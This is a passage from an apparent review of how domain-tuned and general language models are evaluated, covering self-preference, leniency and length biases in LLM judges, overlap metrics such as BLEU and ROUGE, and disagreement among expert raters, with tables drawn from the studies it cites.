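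A judge may also choose its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates these deserved wins from undeserved ones. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions, and its own are better on 80. It picks its own answer on 78 of those 80 and on 10 of the other 20. Most of its 88 wins are deserved, and the bias is in the other 10, which are half of the 20 comparisons it should have lost.

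Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found that much of capable models' preference for their own answers was justified, because those answers were better. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but when they did give one, they were more biased towards it. Reasoning at length before the verdict made models less likely to favour their own answer when it was worse.

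This method requires knowing which answer is right. For open questions, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of their quality. Ansari and colleagues used the seven other judges as the standard. They took the average rank those judges gave an answer and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the other judges ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it second, the self-preference is 2 places. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model that writes good answers is not penalized for ranking them highly.

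| Model | Average rank from all eight judges | Rivals' answers that it ranked below its own | Self-preference, in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 73.7% | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 59.8% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 56.8% | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | 0.73 |
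| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | 0.32 |

On average, the judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, out of a possible seven. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked itself above its rivals, but the other judges mostly agreed, so its bias was below average. Qwen 3.5 seldom ranked its own answers highly, but it still ranked them higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, which could easily move a middling model to the top of a ranking.

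The measure slightly overstates the bias, because each judge that moves its own answer up pushes the others down. If all eight judges had the same bias, this effect would account for about 0.15 of the 1.22 places. A more serious limitation is that physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the standard for comparison is other models' rankings rather than doctors' judgments.

The judges did not know who had written which answer. When the researchers added the names for 200 of the questions, the judges' bias towards their own answers fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Removing the rubric left it at 1.26 in a sample of 100 questions. Something in the answers themselves must cause the bias, perhaps their style or the kind of evidence they offer. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that the bias was more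 closely connected with the length of the answers and a judge's ability to recognise its own than with how easily the judge could predict the text, which is another proposed explanation.

A detailed rubric did not prevent self-preference on HealthBench, even though a judge that only checks criteria has less room for favouritism. The study compared each judge's scores for 12 models with the majority vote of five judges, then subtracted the judge's average difference to remove general leniency. If a judge exceeds the majority by 3 points on average and by 7 for itself, its self-preference is 4 points. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points on the 100-point scale, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9, while the Llama judges showed no strong self-preference. The bias was greater for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy.

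Self-preference persisted even with objective criteria. When the criteria were tests that a computer program either passes or fails, GPT-5 wrongly marked its own failures as passes about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. Such errors were uncommon, since 97% of all its verdicts were correct.

The most practical remedy is a panel of judges from different developers, preferably with no judge grading answers from its own model family. Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five models on instructions that a program can check. The vote reduced its members' self-preference without lowering their accuracy, though some bias remained. Genovese and colleagues describe an earlier panel whose errors in estimating systems' accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.2, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

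An LLM judge can disagree with experts for reasons other than self-preference. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, GPT-4o judged its own answers and those of two medical models, and its ratings differed significantly from the clinicians'. The researchers suspect that it recognised its own writing, but it may equally have missed clinical errors that it would miss in any model's answers. A judge from another developer would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

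The evidence that judges prefer machine-written text in general is also weaker than it looks. Pakull and colleagues report this preference in all six of their judges, based on which way verdicts changed when they swapped the order of the texts. But a judge that simply favours the first position could produce the same pattern.

People may also favor answers written by their own group. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of health answers, measured how much the odds of a higher rating rose when the evaluator and the writer belonged to the same group. The odds ratio, where 1 means no difference, was 2.65 for people rating answers by people, 1.66 for Gemini and 1.23 for GPT-5. These ratios alone cannot rule out that the human answers were better.

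### Leniency

A lenient judge gives higher grades than experts do. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that recommends treatments for children with chronic arthritis. Three paediatric rheumatologists and GPT-5 graded the tool's output for ten cases on four qualities, from 1 (unacceptable) to 3 (excellent).

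| Quality | Rheumatologists' average | Lowest and highest rheumatologist | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2.3 | 2.1 and 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Factual consistency | 1.7 | 1.6 and 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Appropriate treatment | 1.8 | 1.6 and 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Attention to the patient's preferences | 2.4 | 2.1 and 2.6 | 2.8 |

GPT-5's average scores were 0.1 to 0.5 points higher than the rheumatologists'. With ten cases, a difference of 0.1 amounts to one point on one case. GPT-5's scores for safety and factual consistency were also within the range of the three doctors' scores, so only the other two qualities give much reason to call it lenient. The gap was largest on whether the treatment was appropriate, which is the question that most needs a specialist.

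The tool ran on o3, which, like GPT-5, is an OpenAI model. The extra points could therefore reflect general leniency, a preference for a related model, or both. Using another developer's model as the judge or to produce the answers would have helped to separate these explanations. GPT-5 wasn't always lenient. It gave two cases the lowest safety mark because the output lacked dosing and monitoring details, although all three doctors had marked them higher. Barbaric and colleagues describe GPT-5 as stricter about guidelines, while the doctors also drew on experience.

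*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* gives a clearer example of leniency. Every model that graded the written law test gave it a higher score than the examining committee had. GPT-4o's marks for style and language were close to the committee's, but it overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses that the examiners had listed. This kind of leniency probably comes from a lack of knowledge, since a grader can't deduct points for a fault it doesn't notice.

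Leniency also varies with the material. The study of health answers found that MedGemma, a medical model from Google, was more lenient when grading in Kinyarwanda than in English, while GPT-5 was harsher. A correction estimated in one setting may therefore be wrong in another.

If a judge added 0.3 points to every answer, it would still rank the models correctly, but a developer who required an average of 2 before release might approve a model that experts would reject. Experts can correct for this by grading a sample of the answers and subtracting the average difference from the judge's scores. A separate correction for each quality makes sense because the gaps in the arthritis study varied so much. Written scoring guidelines may also help, as they brought GPT-4o's grades for medical answers closer to a clinician's.

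### Which answers gain

Position bias favours a particular kind of answer only if a study always presents one model first. Length and formatting biases favour long, formatted answers, and the two usually act together. With many judges, they give a 400-word answer under headings an advantage over a correct reply in two plain sentences, which a domain-tuned model might learn to write from short reference answers. Overlap metrics favour the shorter reply when the reference is brief.

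Self-preference raises the scores of answers from the judge's own model and, in some model families, from related models. Leniency mostly helps fluent answers with faults that only a specialist would notice, such as recommending a treatment the patient has already tried without success. The judge deducts too few points for these faults, which narrows the gap between a flawed answer and a sound one. A small advantage in length or layout can then be enough to rank the flawed answer higher.

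## Why domain-tuned and general models can swap places

Tuning a model on one field's questions and answers changes both its knowledge and its writing style. The change in style can move overlap scores and LLM judges' scores in opposite directions. A tuned model may then rank above a general one on BLEU but below it with a judge, even if its knowledge is unchanged. The same rankings could also result if tuning damaged the model, or improved its content in ways that the judge missed.

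### From training answers to scores

A tuned model picks up whatever its training answers have in common, including stock phrases, a typical length, and whether they include lists, greetings and warnings. If the references come from the same source, as in the electrocardiography study, these habits raise the model's scores on overlap metrics.

Suppose two models both know that ibuprofen is risky for a patient who takes warfarin. The tuned model answers, "avoid ibuprofen because it increases the risk of bleeding with warfarin". The general model answers:

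"It's best to avoid ibuprofen while taking warfarin, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. Paracetamol is usually a safer choice, and your pharmacist can advise you on the dose."

Ten of the tuned model's 11 words are in the reference, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.91. The general model uses nine of the reference's 11 words but writes 33 words, so it scores 0.41. An LLM judge would probably choose the general model's answer. It deserves some credit for naming a safer painkiller, but many judges would also rate it higher just because it is longer.

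The scores split like this only if the references resemble the training answers, tuning changes the model's style, and the judge prefers the fuller style. The electrocardiography study gives good evidence that tuning changed the style. Ahrens and colleagues published precision and recall separately, so readers can estimate how long each model's answers were.

| Model | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-2 recall | Approximate length (reference = 1) |
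|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 0.290 | 0.525 | 0.259 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.404 | 0.460 | 0.258 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untuned | 0.331 | 0.535 | 0.277 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, tuned | 0.429 | 0.475 | 0.273 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.325 | 0.490 | 0.230 | 1.5 |

The last column is recall divided by precision. The number of matching words cancels out, leaving the answer's length divided by the reference's. This ratio is a rough estimate because the published figures are averages over many answers.

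Tuning cut the 8B model's answers from nearly twice the length of the references to about the same length. The tuned models lead on ROUGE-1 only because of their higher precision. On Lin's original, recall-only ROUGE-1, both tuned models would have scored lower than Claude and both untuned models.

Length doesn't explain everything. The tuned 8B model reproduced fewer of the references' single words than Claude but more of their bigrams, so it had apparently learned some of their phrasing too. The same pattern appears in *Cognitively Layered Data Synthesis for Domain Adaptation of LLMs* (2026), a study of space surveillance. Tuning an 8B Qwen model raised BLEU-1, which counts single-word matches, from 21.3 to 52.1 out of 100, or 2.4 times. BLEU-4, which also counts runs of up to four words, rose almost four times, from 5.0 to 19.3. The paper attributes the gains to closer alignment with the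 field's patterns of expression.

A model may have an advantage on BLEU even before any tuning. The untuned Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.096 on BLEU and Claude scored 0.069, although the judge ranked Claude first. Llama 3.3 70B, a closely related model, wrote the references, so the two Llama models probably had some similarities in how they write.

### When tuning changes the content

Style doesn't affect a model's score on a multiple-choice test, because the model only has to pick an option. Ahrens and colleagues had an expert check 534 such questions on electrocardiography. The 8B model answered 73.0% of them correctly before tuning and 84.3% after, while Claude answered 81.7%. Tuning therefore seems to have added some knowledge of cardiology. The tuned model's score may be slightly inflated, since the questions came from the same documents as the training pairs.

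The judge may also have missed some of this improvement. The expert reviewed 20 answers from one version of the tuned 8B model and agreed with the judge on all 13 it had marked correct. Of the seven the judge had marked wrong, the expert considered three correct and one partly correct. If the judge wrongly rejected answers at the same rate on the rest of the test, its score for the tuned model was too low, though seven answers are too few to show by how much. The expert reviewed none of Claude's answers for this check, so Claude's score may have been too low for the same reason.

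The cardiologist found that the tuned models did as well as the untuned versions or better on ten factual questions like those in the training data, and never gave a completely wrong answer. But on 40 more complex questions in other formats, they did slightly worse than the untuned versions, and completely wrong answers became more common. Ahrens and colleagues suspect that the training questions were too simple and too similar to each other.

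*Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs* (2025), a study of questions about academia, found that tuning raised BLEU-4 on open-ended questions by an average of 164%. But across all question types, about 31% of results were worse after tuning. Most of the losses were on questions with several correct options, which required more reasoning. A developer who looked only at BLEU would have missed these losses.

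Large gains in overlap can also come with small gains in tested knowledge. Kim (2025), in *MedBioLM*, tuned GPT-4o on medical questions. On long answers about medicines, BLEU rose from 0.98 to 2.49 out of 100 and ROUGE-2 from 4.2 to 8.8. On MedQA, a multiple-choice set based on the US medical licensing exam, accuracy rose only from 87% to 88%. This suggests most of the gain in overlap was stylistic, although tuning helped more on questions about research abstracts.

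### The clinical Llama 2 study

Sun and colleagues tuned the 7B chat version of Meta's Llama 2 with one pass through 5,000 conversations between patients and doctors, then compared it with the untuned model using overlap metrics and an LLM judge. The judge, GPT-4, graded the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The manuscript is dated April 2024 but appeared in March 2026, so the models are old. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equal.

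| Score | Answers per model | Untuned | Tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 84 | 0.0033 | 0.0216 | 0.004 |
| ROUGE-1 | 84 | 0.182 | 0.221 | 0.007 |
| ROUGE-L | 84 | 0.170 | 0.206 | 0.010 |
| METEOR | 84 | 0.100 | 0.123 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4, accuracy | 20 | 2.80 | 2.65 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4, comprehensiveness | 20 | 3.55 | 3.30 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, helpfulness | 20 | 3.25 | 3.15 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4, relevance | 20 | 2.75 | 2.60 | 0.69 |

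The overlap metrics favour the tuned model, while GPT-4's grades don't clearly favour either one. Sun and colleagues call this a "profound disagreement", but their results don't support a phrase that strong. In GPT-4's accuracy grades for all 20 questions, listed in the appendix, the models tied on nine, the untuned model led on seven and the tuned model led on four, never by more than one point.

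The published p-values match a test that treats the grades as two unrelated groups. Both models answered the same 20 questions, so comparing their grades question by question is more sensitive. For accuracy, this gives a p-value of about 0.38 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points in the untuned model's favour to 0.2 points in the tuned model's favour. The results are therefore consistent with GPT-4 grading either model slightly higher on average.

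A much larger sample would be necessary to find out. The accuracy grades have a standard deviation of about 1.2. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.15 points with two unrelated groups, the number of answers per model is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.2² / 0.15² ≈ 1,000

Here 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection. Comparing grades question by question would require only about 200 questions, because the paired differences vary less, with a standard deviation of about 0.75.

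The overlap metrics also covered over four times as many answers. If the BLEU gap had been just as large and variable on only 20 answers per model, its p-value would have been about 0.16. Part of the contrast between the two halves of the table therefore comes from sample size.

The references are another weakness. ChatGPT generated the 5,000 conversations from a database of diseases, although the abstract mentions authentic transcripts. A higher BLEU score therefore means an answer reads more like ChatGPT writing as a doctor. For a patient with a hoarse voice, the reference suggests a growth on the vocal cords and lists several tests. The tuned model's answer also suggests a vocal cord lesion and some tests, while the untuned model's answer is a numbered list of common causes, starting with viral infections and overuse. The tuned answer follows the reference's pattern more closely, but it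 isn't obviously more useful to someone who may just have a cold.

In the appendix, sample answers from both models stop mid-sentence, and some invent the patient's next lines. Sun and colleagues excluded truncated outputs from the 84 answers they scored for overlap. If the 20 answers that GPT-4 graded had the same problems as those in the appendix, some of its low grades may reflect these faults more than either model's medical knowledge.

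The researchers regret that no doctor rated any of the answers. The study provides reasonable evidence that tuning moved the model's wording towards the references, but hardly any that the judge preferred the untuned model. It can't show which model gives safer advice.

### Reasoning models and verbose answers

A general model can score low on overlap metrics because of its style, even when no domain-tuned model is in the comparison. In *KnowMT-Bench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models 801 questions about medicine, finance and law. They scored the answers with BLEU, ROUGE and a measure called factual F1. One language model splits each answer into separate statements, and another checks whether the reference supports each statement and whether the answer covers each fact in the reference. Factual F1 combines the share of statements supported with the share of facts covered.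 On 1,687 of these checks, the automatic verdicts had an F1 of 83.6% against the majority view of human annotators.

The table shows seven of the models, with scores out of 100. DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Factual F1 | Reference facts covered | Tokens per correct fact | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
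| GPT-4o | 29.0 | 41.9 | 226 | 23.5 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.3 | 49.0 | 339 | 16.5 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4 | 57.0 | 674 | 12.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.9 | 38.2 | 365 | 19.6 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.6 | 51.6 | 604 | 13.2 | 1.6 |
| QwQ 32B | 21.3 | 38.7 | 526 | 16.1 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4 | 33.3 | 404 | 21.2 | 3.7 |

Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest factual F1 of all 13 models but the third-highest ROUGE-L. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the second-largest share of the reference facts but scored lowest on both ROUGE-L and BLEU-4. QwQ scored 7% lower than Qwen 2.5 32B, an ordinary model from the same developer, on factual F1, but 37% lower on BLEU-4. DeepSeek-R1 scored 11% lower than DeepSeek-V3 on factual F1 and 32% lower on BLEU-4.

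The researchers suspect that the reasoning models' style lowers their overlap scores. Length could explain much of this, since these models used far more tokens per correct fact and long answers can't score high on BLEU or ROUGE F1. The study doesn't control for length, so wording may have mattered less than the table suggests. Length can also lower factual F1, which counts a true statement as unsupported if the reference doesn't contain it.

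The same benchmark includes two tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B. HuatuoGPT, tuned for medicine, raised factual F1 on the medical questions from 29.6 to 34.5 and used 163 tokens per correct fact, down from 261. It also contradicted the references more often. Fin-R1, tuned for finance, lowered factual F1 on the finance questions from 16.5 to 14.5, so a judge that preferred the general model on those questions might be right.

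### Astronomy, encyclopedia articles and law

Domain-tuned models don't always score higher than general models on overlap metrics. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems from the US astronomy olympiad, a competition for school students. GPT-5 compared each answer with the reference solution and gave it 1, 0.5 or 0 points. The table covers the 204 problems without images.

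| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-L | GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstroSage 70B, tuned for astronomy | 0.0204 | 0.197 | 0.333 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, general | 0.0224 | 0.206 | 0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, general | 0.0115 | 0.191 | 0.681 |

AstroSage scores lower than Llama on overlap but higher with the judge, the reverse of the electrocardiography result. Against Claude, it scores higher on overlap but much lower with the judge. The style explanation fits both comparisons fairly well. AstroSage's training probably included few olympiad solutions, so it had little chance to learn their phrasing. Claude's low BLEU doesn't mean its astronomy is poor, because a correct derivation can use different steps from the reference.

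The gaps between AstroSage and Llama are small and should be interpreted with some caution. According to the judge, AstroSage got 15 more answers right out of 204, and its BLEU score was only slightly lower. Claude, as a second judge, gave AstroSage a similar score of 0.363 but did not grade Llama 3.1 70B. The two kinds of score agreed on another astronomy model, AstroLLaMA 3 8B, which scored below the general Llama 3 8B on both ROUGE-L and GPT-5's grading.

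BLEU and ROUGE-L also ranked the models differently from each other. Across the models in the study, the correlation with the judge's score was 0.68 for ROUGE-L and -0.60 for BLEU. No astronomer graded the answers, but a judge can grade much more reliably against a reference solution with a definite result than on an open medical question.

Overlap metrics and an LLM judge can agree that tuning helped but disagree about which tuned model is best. Lenin and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B on synthetic questions about 20 European cities, which they generated in four ways. GPT-5 judged answers to 250 test questions against reference answers. These are the results for the larger of two training sets.

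| Model or tuning method | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama 3 8B | 0.026 | 0.146 | 0.251 | 4.2% |
| EntiGraph | 0.028 | 0.148 | 0.224 | 0.8% |
| Knowledge-Instruct | 0.065 | 0.246 | 0.308 | 5.4% |
| InstructLab | 0.073 | 0.305 | 0.261 | 26.6% |
| EmbGen | 0.059 | 0.284 | 0.228 | 28.2% |

BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and the judge all scored EmbGen well above the untuned model, but METEOR scored it lower. METEOR gives most weight to recall, so it probably penalised the untuned model's extra words less. Knowledge-Instruct had the highest METEOR score but very few correct answers. On another test, based on Wikipedia articles, the untuned model had the highest METEOR score, 0.269, but the judge marked none of its answers correct.

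The judge's instructions may explain why it didn't favour the untuned model's style. The rubric lowers the mark for relevance when an answer contains unnecessary information, and style doesn't count towards the verdict of "correct". EmbGen's narrow lead over InstructLab means little, because the researchers used the judge's verdicts to pick EmbGen's best configuration. But the gap between these two and the untuned model is too large to be explained by that choice.

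An LLM judge can also prefer expert answers to a general model's. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), GPT-4o answered questions about statutes with the relevant legal text provided, then judged its answers against expert references. It preferred its own answer in only 17.5% of comparisons. This suggests that an LLM judge doesn't always reward a chat model's style, even when that style is its own.

Human ratings are rarer in these comparisons. *Legal Evalutions and Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024) compared general models with a law-tuned one, lawyer-llama-13b-v2, on Chinese legal cases. The tuned model had the highest ROUGE-2, at 0.19, but human evaluators gave their highest rating to the general models GPT-4o, o1-preview and Qwen2-7B. All three received exactly 3.85, so the ratings were probably too coarse to separate good models. Still, the result is consistent with the cardiologist's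 preference for Claude over the tuned 8B model.

### How to separate the explanations

The electrocardiography study suggests that style, damage and unnoticed improvement can all be present in one model. Four controls would help researchers estimate how much each contributes when a tuned model scores higher than a general model on overlap metrics but lower with an LLM judge.

| Control | Result if style explains the split | Result if tuning damaged the model | Result if the judge missed an improvement |
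|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite all answers to one style and length | Both gaps shrink | The judge still prefers the general model | The tuned model keeps part of its overlap lead |
| Use references from another source | The tuned model loses its overlap lead | The judge still prefers the general model | The tuned model keeps part of its overlap lead |
| Test on material from unseen sources | The tuned model loses its overlap lead | Experts find more errors in the tuned model's answers | Experts find fewer errors in the tuned model's answers |
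| Have experts rate answers without knowing the model | Experts rate the models about equally | Experts prefer the general model | Experts prefer the tuned model |

Researchers could have another model rewrite every answer in plain prose of about 60 words, without adding or removing facts. They would then have to check that the facts were unchanged, for example by splitting both versions into separate statements, as in *KnowMT-Bench*. Keeping every fact is hard when a general model's answer contains three times as many as the tuned model's, because cutting it to 60 words would remove useful advice as well as padding.

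It would be easier to rewrite only the general model's answers in the style of the references, without changing their content. If Claude's BLEU on the electrocardiography questions rose from 0.07 to 0.12 after such a rewrite, style would explain the small model's entire lead.

Cardiologists, or a language model unrelated to Llama, could write new reference answers to the same 417 questions. Lenin and colleagues did something similar with their questions about cities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the test questions and references, while a different model had generated the training pairs. The best tuned models still gained on BLEU, ROUGE and the judge's verdicts, which is good evidence that they had learned facts and not only one writer's habits. New references may still share a format with the training answers, so researchers should also compare the length and layout of the two sets.

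Medical training alone doesn't seem to give a model much advantage on overlap scores. *DocTalk* (2026) tested six models on a new set of medical questions before tuning any of them on it. The general Llama 3.1 8B had the highest ROUGE-L, 0.24, slightly ahead of two medically trained models, Meditron-3-8B and Llama3-Med42-8B. It also led on a measure that counts shared medical concepts instead of words, scoring 0.23 while those two scored between 0.20 and 0.22. These gaps are small, but a medical model that knew much more should have led at least on shared concepts.

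Ahrens and colleagues had one cardiologist write the additional questions and rate the answers, and they don't mention hiding the models' names. *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025) hid the names when it asked healthcare professionals which of two answers to a medical question from Reddit they preferred. The models compared included the Aloe models, which were tuned for medicine, and the general models they were built from. The choices were roughly balanced. The paper explains that the questions were easy for all the models, so the choice came down to personal taste. A useful test needs questions hard enough for the models to make mistakes.

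Researchers can also use expert grades to test the judge for a bias about style. They subtract the experts' grade for each answer from the judge's grade and check whether the difference depends on how closely the answer resembles the reference. *BenGER* (2026) did this with 45 solutions to German legal problems, 15 of them by language models, which human reviewers had graded without knowing who wrote them. The difference correlated at -0.54 with BLEU, -0.44 with ROUGE and -0.43 with METEOR. The more closely a solution resembled the reference, the lower the judge tended to grade it relative to the reviewers.

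The style explanation predicts this correlation for a tuned model. But a judge that gives nearly every solution a middling grade would produce the same correlation if good solutions tend to resemble the reference, because it grades good work too low and poor work too high regardless of style. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers would have to compare solutions that experts graded the same but that differ in their overlap with the reference.

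## What experts prefer and how far they agree

Experts judge several qualities at once, weigh them differently, and often disagree about which of two answers is better. Checking a score against expert grades nevertheless assumes that those grades are correct.

### What an expert is asked to prefer

An expert preference is a specialist's choice between answers under particular instructions. Suppose one reply to the patient on warfarin says only "avoid ibuprofen". Another adds a safer painkiller and the signs of internal bleeding, but gives the wrong maximum dose of paracetamol. The first reply is more accurate and easier to follow, but less complete. Doctors might disagree about which is safer, because one might worry most about the wrong dose and another about a patient who doesn't recognise a bleed. A doctor who gives only an overall preference has to weigh all this, and the choice doesn't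 show how much each consideration mattered.

The same split can occur with real answers. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) had six physicians rate answers that other physicians, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B had written to 100 patients' questions. The table gives the results when they rated single sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answers written by | Medically correct | Relevant to the question | Mentions risks |
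|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.31 |

The physicians' answers were at least as correct as the models' but came last on relevance. All three sources did poorly on mentioning risks.

### Experts in seven fields

Xu and colleagues ran the first targeted study of how to evaluate long answers. They recruited 13 people through the freelancing site Upwork to cover biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing and history. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in the field, which is a lower standard of expertise than in a study with board-certified specialists.

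The 140 questions came from two Reddit forums. Users posted them after the training cutoff of the tested version of GPT-3, so the model could not have memorised the replies. For 75 questions, the experts compared a GPT-3 answer with a popular human one. For the other 65, they compared two human answers, one with more upvotes than the other. The experts picked the better answer in each pair, said whether the choice was difficult, and explained it in a paragraph. Each of the 260 judgments took 15 to 30 minutes, or roughly 65 to 130 hours in total.

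On average across the fields, the experts preferred GPT-3's answer 61.8% of the time. The figure was 90% in economics and law but only 24.4% in history, where the questions were the most complex and the human answers averaged 356 words. When comparing two human answers, the experts preferred the one with more upvotes 62.4% of the time. Popularity on Reddit is therefore a weak guide to quality, yet many tests use popular Reddit answers as references.

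The researchers analysed 50 explanations that experts gave for their choices and 50 from crowdworkers who had compared answers for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searches the web. The experts mentioned factuality in 36 explanations and the crowdworkers in 20. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers based their choice on conciseness or specific detail more often than experts did, and a reader can judge both without knowing the subject. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups.

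The contrast is plausible, but factors other than expertise could explain it. The two groups judged different questions, and only the experts were required to explain their judgments. The experts' explanations averaged 174 words and the crowdworkers' 46, so the experts had more room to mention factuality. The difference between 12 and six could also be due to chance.

The experts often disagreed with each other. Kappa was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history (the other three fields had one expert each). A kappa of 0.40 means the two economists chose the same answer on about 14 of 20 questions, compared with ten if they had guessed.

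For example, two physicists disagreed about one of the answers to a question on how a loudspeaker produces several frequencies at once. The answer compared sound to colliding ocean waves. One physicist rejected it because ocean waves are transverse and sound waves are longitudinal, while the other preferred it because the comparison made the idea easier to grasp. Both had a reasonable case, and a reference answer could not settle which was right.

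### Scores against the experts' choices

Xu and colleagues then tested how often automatic scores picked the answer the experts preferred. The BLEURT metric uses a language model trained to imitate human ratings. The two trained models in the table learned from the WebGPT crowdworkers' preferences.

| Way of choosing | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.57 |
| ROUGE | 0.58 |
| BLEURT | 0.62 |
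| Longformer, a small trained model | 0.67 |
| Always the longer answer | 0.68 |
| GPT-3, trained on preferences | 0.69 |
| Another expert | 0.80 |

The first three rows cover 109 pairs, because the history questions had no spare Reddit answer to use as a reference. With so few pairs, random guessing would reach ROUGE's 0.58 about 6% of the time. The scores were also tested on a slightly easier set than the experts were. It had at most 129 pairs, apparently because the researchers dropped the 11 on which two experts disagreed.

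Always choosing the longer answer beat every metric that used a reference, even though this rule ignores what the answers say. Any score that tends to rise with length would also do well on these pairs, whether or not it reflects factual accuracy. The trained GPT-3 model's score of 0.69 is therefore poor evidence that it had learned to recognise good economics or biology.

A better test uses the pairs in which experts preferred the shorter answer, because a score based only on length gets all of those wrong. Crowdworkers' coherence judgments can also expose such a score, since they chose the longer answer in only 38% of comparisons between a human and a WebGPT answer. The trained GPT-3 model's accuracy on those judgments was 0.45, worse than guessing.

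Experts themselves may choose longer answers partly for their length. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 practising US attorneys and 30 tasks from commercial legal work, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to write excellent, good and intermediate answers to each task. In single comparisons, the attorneys chose the answer that was meant to be better 66.9% of the time.

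The better answers were usually longer, so the researchers rewrote the weaker answer in some pairs to reverse which was longer, and had attorneys judge 300 of these comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the attorneys' advantage over guessing, or 11 of the 17 percentage points, was associated with length. This assumes that extra length helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Some of the preference for longer answers may be deserved, but much of a score's agreement with these attorneys could also come from length.

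### The limit that disagreement sets

Suppose two experts judge 100 pairs of answers and disagree on 20. On each of those 20, a score can match only one of them. Even if it matches both on the other 80, its average agreement with the two is

(80 × 2 + 20 × 1) / 200 = 90%

In general, the upper limit on how often a score can agree with single experts is halfway between the rate at which experts agree with each other and 100%, so a score that agrees with them 75% of the time is closer to the limit than it looks.

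The largest dataset on expert agreement comes from medicine. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 marks by 186 physicians. Each mark records whether an answer met one criterion, and for most answers two physicians marked each criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. An automatic grader can match only one of two conflicting marks, so none could match more than about 89% of all the marks.

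Most of the variation in the marks depended on the particular case. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and differences between physicians, such as how strictly they marked, explained 2.4%. The disagreement rate was 28.0% when the question lacked context or was ambiguous, 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% when neither problem was present. Writing fuller questions should therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, since these categories explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

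Computer scientists also disagree about long reports. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had pairs of experts rank reports by six AI research tools on 200 questions. The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of report pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers report that agreement rises to 82.9% with half credit for cases where only one expert called a tie. Half credit could raise it to 77.5% at most, so they probably gave full credit. If so, the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of report pairs.

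The experts differed in their reasons as well as their verdicts. In a smaller part of the study, they also rated each report on relevance, completeness and citations. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and completeness, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Experts agreed more when they compared one strong, one middling and one weak tool. That higher agreement may not hold when they compare a domain-tuned model with a general one of similar quality.

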